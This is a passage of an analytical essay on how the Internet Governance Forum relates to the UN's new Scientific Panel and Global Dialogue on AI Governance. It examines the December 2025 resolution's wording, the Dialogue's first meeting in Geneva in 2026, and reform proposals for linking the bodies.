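The wider argument over AI in the review was about money and technology for developing countries. Global Partners Digital reports that the G77 sought firmer commitments on training and technology transfer, while the EU and others wanted to keep the review technology-neutral and consistent with the Compact. The EU's side largely prevailed, but India said that the fellowship and research programmes "could be a game-changer" for poorer countries.

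In paragraph 85, states promise to use "existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms" to build AI capacity. The words "multi-stakeholder mechanisms" first appeared in this passage on 3 December, two months after the network had described itself as "an already existing, well established multistakeholder mechanism on AI". The resemblance may be a coincidence, since both phrases are standard UN vocabulary. The network can still cite the paragraph when it offers its help, though no agency has to accept.

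### Does the resolution leave AI to the new bodies?

The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) has four paragraphs on AI. In paragraph 84, states note the Compact's approaches to governing AI. Paragraphs 85 and 86 cover training, access to models and computing power, and the inter-agency group's work. In paragraph 87, states note the work to establish the Panel and welcome the Dialogue, "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders". The four paragraphs do not mention the Forum, and the one report they require on AI goes to the Dialogue.

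The next section, on Internet governance, opens in paragraph 88 with the 2005 definition, to which states did not add AI. In paragraph 96, they call the Forum the "primary" platform for "Internet governance issues, including emerging issues". Emerging issues here are a kind of Internet governance issue, so the Forum is not named the primary platform for AI in general. A government that wants the Forum to stick to the Internet can also cite paragraph 106, where states warn against "wasteful duplication of resources and decision-making processes".

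This is good evidence that states see the Panel and the Dialogue as the UN's main venues for AI governance. Kleinwächter reads the text similarly, with the Compact as the overall framework for AI. But the evidence gives little reason to exclude the Forum. The four paragraphs don't give the new bodies exclusive authority over AI, and it would be strange to infer it from a welcome for a meeting that lasts two days a year. The warning about duplication also applies only weakly to the Forum, which makes no decisions, though its AI work does use money and staff time.

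### May the Forum go on discussing AI?

Kleinwächter argues that the 2005 definition is broad enough to be relevant to AI governance, because most new digital policy concerns things that run on the Internet. The argument is weaker for AI that has little to do with the Internet. The separate sections also suggest that governments do not regard AI policy as simply a part of Internet governance.

Paragraph 102 is better evidence. It says that the Forum should keep serving as a platform for dialogue while drawing developing countries further into "discussions on Internet governance and emerging technologies". The "and" makes emerging technologies a subject in addition to Internet governance. AI is almost certainly one of them, since paragraph 34, on the future of work, refers to "emerging technologies such as automation, robotics and artificial intelligence". In paragraph 97, states also welcome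 the Forum's policy networks, and the Forum had been running one on AI for more than two years. So the Forum may go on discussing AI, including AI that is only loosely connected to the Internet.

The Forum's right to pass on the results is almost as clear. Paragraph 100 calls on it to report the outcomes of its meetings and year-round work to "relevant United Nations entities and processes". The Dialogue is a UN process, and a report on AI policy is relevant to it.

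The same paragraph is less clear about what the recipients must do. It calls on several bodies, including the Commission on Science and Technology for Development and "all relevant United Nations entities", to take the Forum's outcomes into account, but this second list leaves out the word "processes". The Dialogue is a yearly meeting, so it is more naturally a process than an entity. The Panel might count as an entity, but its job is to assess research, and the Forum's messages are not research. The Forum can therefore send its work on AI to both bodies, but the resolution does not clearly ask either to use it.

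## Both forums at work: what 2026 has shown

The Panel and the Dialogue both started work in 2026, which was also the Forum's first year as a permanent body.

More than 2,600 people applied for the Panel's 40 seats, and the General Assembly appointed the members in February. The Assembly had created the Panel without a vote, but it had to vote on the appointments. Ukraine abstained because the list included Andrei Neznamov, who runs an AI research institute at the Russian bank Sberbank. (Kleinwächter writes in *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the German domain registry DENIC, that Ukraine voted against, but in the statement he cites, Ukraine says it abstained.) The United States objected to the Panel's existence.

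The Panel first met in Madrid in April. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, told the members he expected recommendations on overcoming the "silent colonialism" of five American AI companies, although their mandate is to write reports that don't prescribe policy. They published the first report on 1 July. According to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), it is 50 pages long and covers subjects from AI research and the economy to security and child protection. The main problem it describes is that governments need evidence before they act, but AI moves so fast that the evidence may come too late. Delegates had five days to read it before the Dialogue opened. The next report is due in April 2027.

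The Panel's co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who had been vice-chair of the Forum's Leadership Panel. Her earlier role is the main link between the Forum and the Panel for now, since Kleinwächter finds no other Internet specialist among the Panel's 40 members.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on an international law blog, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The co-chairs' summary counts more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, as CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports. The higher figure may include people who registered but did not come. More than 60 ministers attended, which supports the argument that ministers will come to a meeting that reserves time for them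 and leads to a negotiation, though two other large UN technology events in Geneva that week probably helped.

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, the ambassadors who chaired the Dialogue, had collected more than 1,500 written submissions, according to a press briefing in the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's envoy for digital technology supplied a joint secretariat. Under the UN programme, the Panel had an hour on the first morning to present its report, governments had two hours for statements, and a mixed group of speakers had one hour. Sessions followed on four themes: AI's effects on society, help for poorer countries, safety and compatible rules, and human rights. Governments had another 90 minutes on the second afternoon.

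In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) warned against "two days of scripted national statements". The organisers avoided that, though prepared statements still filled a good part of the plenary time.

The Dialogue was harder to get into than the Forum. Participants needed accreditation, and nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates the Dialogue "partly open", with medium barriers for civil society. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* summarises a joint report that several civil society coalitions wrote after the meeting. The coalitions asked for help with visas, for the organisers to confirm speakers at least two weeks ahead, and for a way for people who never get the floor to contribute.

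One product of the December 2025 review, the survey of AI training across UN agencies, did reach the Dialogue. According to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the agencies found 623 initiatives across 66 UN entities, and only 87 of those initiatives involved more than one entity. This finding is useful to anyone worried about duplication. Results from the summit's follow-up can therefore reach the Dialogue, but they do so through the agencies rather than the Forum.

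### Where governments disagreed

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" reported by the co-chairs. The first is that AI holds promise if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who benefits. The third is that human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

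The convergence on human rights is doubtful. In their EJIL: Talk! post, Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns read the statements that delegations submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The statements from the G77 and China, Türkiye, and Japan did not mention human rights. Leaving them out of a short statement is weak evidence of opposition, and Japan is hardly hostile to rules, since it led the G7 when the group drew up its AI principles. But many governments have to agree on a statement for the whole G77, so the omission there was probably deliberate.

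Ayalew and his co-authors also criticise the statements for offering "very little in terms of a relevant forum" to keep AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. Secretary-General Guterres did warn at the opening about "killer robots" and about civilian AI chips moving to the battlefield, the UN reported. Governments had a reason not to address weapons, because the Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI and a separate UN expert group on autonomous weapons was due to hold its final session in September.

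This excuse doesn't apply to civilian AI, which can also threaten security, for instance through cyberattacks. On 20 July, 1,384 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI could develop faster than humans can control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to manage the pace. Nothing in the co-chairs' four areas comes close to addressing this. The criticism is therefore fair, but a better agenda would have had limited effect, because several of the leading AI companies are American and the US government rejects the Dialogue. Michael Kratsios of the White House dismissed it in February as a "bureaucratic monster", according to DENIC.

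China supports the UN process but has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Twenty-nine countries signed its treaty in Shanghai nine days after the Dialogue, and the organisation had 38 members by the end of August. DENIC notes that the treaty gives a role only to states. Kenya, the host of this year's Forum, was among the first to sign.

Ayalew and his co-authors think the Dialogue is most likely to produce real commitments on access to AI technology, together with the ability to set conditions on it. That seems right, since the subject came up repeatedly and developing countries have a strong interest in it. The Forum has little to offer on this subject because it has no computing power or money to hand out.

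### The Forum looks for readers

On 2 April, a working group of the Forum's advisory group held a webinar on how to use the Forum's permanent status. The main speaker, David Souter, an expert on technology and development, described the Forum as competing in a "marketplace for ideas and influence". He asked how much it affects thinking in major governments, the World Bank, the World Trade Organization or the boardrooms of large technology companies. He said many of the people it hopes to influence don't know about its work.

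In *Beyond permanence*, Cassa and Esterhuysen (2026) built a reform plan on the discussion. They are sympathetic to the Forum but criticise it bluntly. They write that its messages are produced by selecting extracts overnight from what workshop organisers send in, a process they call "not adequate", and that some past evaluations of the Forum read like promotional material. These criticisms make it harder to argue that the Dialogue should rely on the Forum's conclusions about AI. They are also consistent with the Policy Network's failure, after three years, to name any government that had acted on its recommendations.

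The most concrete remedy came from Jordan Carter of .AU, Australia's domain name body. He suggested that the Forum choose one or two topics a year, such as age limits for social media, and write short briefs for decision-makers that set out the options and trade-offs. Cassa and Esterhuysen would have the Forum stay with a topic for two or three years, tie it to a specific decision, and then ask the brief's recipients whether they had read and used it. The follow-up is the best part of the plan because it would give the Forum its first evidence of whether it has influence. They also want an independent assessment in which people outside the Forum say what they know about it.

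A second group of remedies concerns the Forum's links to other UN processes. Cassa and Esterhuysen propose that named people follow the main negotiations, including those in the new AI bodies, and deliver the Forum's work in time to be useful. William Lee of the Australian government wanted the Forum to show its worth before the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact.

The third is the dialogue among governments that states requested in December. Isabel Lois of the Swiss government saw it as an easier way in for governments that don't know the Forum, provided it did not become a separate intergovernmental track. Experts who met in New York in April agreed. Their 68 recommendations included a "Government Dialogue" adapted from the sessions for ministers that host countries already organise. This is the cautious choice, and it keeps negotiation out of the Forum. But a slightly altered version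 of those sessions is unlikely to satisfy the governments that wanted much more.

The Policy Network on AI was renewed for 2026, but it did not get the permanent, funded track it had requested in 2025. CADE's *IGF MAG approves four Policy Networks for 2026* (2026) reports that in June the advisory group approved four networks from more than 60 proposals, on AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and open digital infrastructure. The approval came less than six months before the Forum's annual meeting, which left the members little time to produce anything.

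The Forum's funding was still unsettled in the spring. States had asked the Secretary-General in December for proposals on sustainable funding, and in April Cassa and Esterhuysen still listed stable funding among the things the Forum needed to secure. Speakers at the webinar disagreed about where the money should come from. Mona Gaballa of the Internet Society wanted to end the dependence on donations. Craig Stanley-Adamson of the British government defended donations as part of the Forum's past success and wanted companies to give more. It is unclear whether the Secretary-General has since made a proposal, or whether American withdrawals from UN bodies this year have affected UN DESA or the Forum. Because the planned new posts depend on UN funding, a shortfall in American contributions could hurt the Forum more than it would have when the secretariat relied on donations.

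### Nairobi, 14 to 18 December

Kenya will host the Forum's next meeting. Its ambassador, Abraham Korir Sing'Oei, first proposed the theme "Governing the Future of Intelligence". Some members of the advisory group thought "governing" sounded too much like government. Others pointed out that "intelligence" also means espionage, and asked whether the CIA and Mossad should be invited. The final theme, according to APC (2026), is "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence: Our Shared Responsibility". The new wording makes the Internet, rather than AI, the thing to be governed and treats AI as the setting.

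The organisers received 728 proposals, including some for award and networking sessions. On 5 December the IGF (2026) published a schedule of 359 sessions in 14 rooms. A programme this large has room for almost any AI subject, but it also makes the Forum's view of AI hard to identify afterwards.

### The two meetings side by side

| | Internet Governance Forum | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
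|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Tunis Agenda of 2005; permanent since resolution 80/173 | Resolution 79/325; states decide in 2027 whether it continues |
| Who may attend | Anyone, free of charge, in person or online | Governments and accredited participants; nobody in a purely personal capacity |
| Who sets the agenda | A 40-member advisory group drawn from governments, companies, civil society and technical experts | Two ambassadors, after consultations, within topics listed by the Assembly |
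| Outputs | Messages and volunteers' reports; no negotiated text | Co-chairs' summary; in 2027 also consultations among governments on "common understandings" |
| Link to scientific evidence | No formal link | The Panel presents its report every year |
| Money and staff | Secretariat under UN DESA, which has depended on donations; long-term funding unsettled | Joint secretariat from ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital envoy; donors help with travel |

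Hardly anyone seems to have argued for a merger in 2026. The IGF's Policy Network on AI came close in January 2025, when it wanted the Dialogue to grow out of the Forum. Its *PNAI Submission* (2026), dated 7 May, asks the Dialogue to connect existing efforts "rather than creating parallel structures", and names the Forum alongside the OECD, the AI summits and AI for Good. The retreat is sensible. Governments have to look for common understandings at the Dialogue next year, while the Forum's supporters have just spent a year keeping negotiation out of the Forum. A merged body would have to settle that conflict, and since governments would write its rules, the Forum's openness would probably suffer.

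Other groups would keep the two separate but give the Dialogue an advisory group like the Forum's. The Global Digital Justice Forum proposed this, according to CADE's *Civil society submission calls for rights-based approach in global AI governance dialogue*. So did the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, which also want working groups to prepare for the 2027 meeting, and want consultations held through the Forum's national and regional offshoots. They have a point about the agenda, because at present everyone except the two ambassadors can only make suggestions. The groups want the organisers to explain publicly what they did with those suggestions.

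But the Forum's advisory group is an odd model to copy now. Cassa and Esterhuysen complain that it spends most of its year building the programme and has too little time for strategy. The Dialogue lasts two days, and the Assembly has already listed its topics. A large committee would also revive the argument with governments such as Iran, which want non-governmental participants in a supporting role. The Centre and its partner mention a smaller step, a liaison who would help the co-chairs work with everyone else. That would probably achieve much of the same with less difficulty.

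Those who want to keep AI governance separate from Internet governance are mainly people in business and computer science. As Kleinwächter describes it in DENIC, they regard AI governance as a new problem that needs new principles. The Internet's domain names and addresses need worldwide coordination, which isn't possible for data and algorithms, the critical resources of AI. The difference is real, but it has little bearing on where people should discuss AI, because the Forum has never run the domain name system and its mandate forbids it to do so. The other camp, mostly from the Internet community, replies that AI could not exist without the Internet and that the principles of Internet governance carry over. That goes too far. Experience in running open meetings carries over well enough, but testing a dangerous model requires different knowledge.

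A formal channel between the two has the most support. In May, participants in EuroDIG proposed that the Forum's advisory group and the Panel exchange non-voting liaisons. The Policy Network wants the Panel to present its findings at the Forum, and the Forum's work to inform the Dialogue about practical problems. The civil society coalitions want the Dialogue's co-chairs to consult people in person at the Forum. In April, the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development took a step towards this by adopting a resolution asking the Forum to cooperate closely with the Dialogue while avoiding duplication, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in April 2026* (2026). This request is more explicit than anything in the December resolution, although, in Kleinwächter's summary, only the Forum has a duty to cooperate.

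So far little has come of it. In June, the Forum's advisory group postponed its discussion of liaisons, which is strange given that the Forum's supporters complain that others overlook it. A non-voting liaison would require few resources and would hardly threaten the Panel's independence, but its value would depend on what the Forum has to send. A well-documented brief on how AI rules work in countries that researchers seldom study might be useful to the Panel, which reviews research, but a digest of 359 sessions would not.

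The dates are convenient for trying this. A brief from Nairobi in December could reach the Panel before its April report and the co-chairs before the second Dialogue, which meets in New York in May 2027. Governments review the Compact a few months later.
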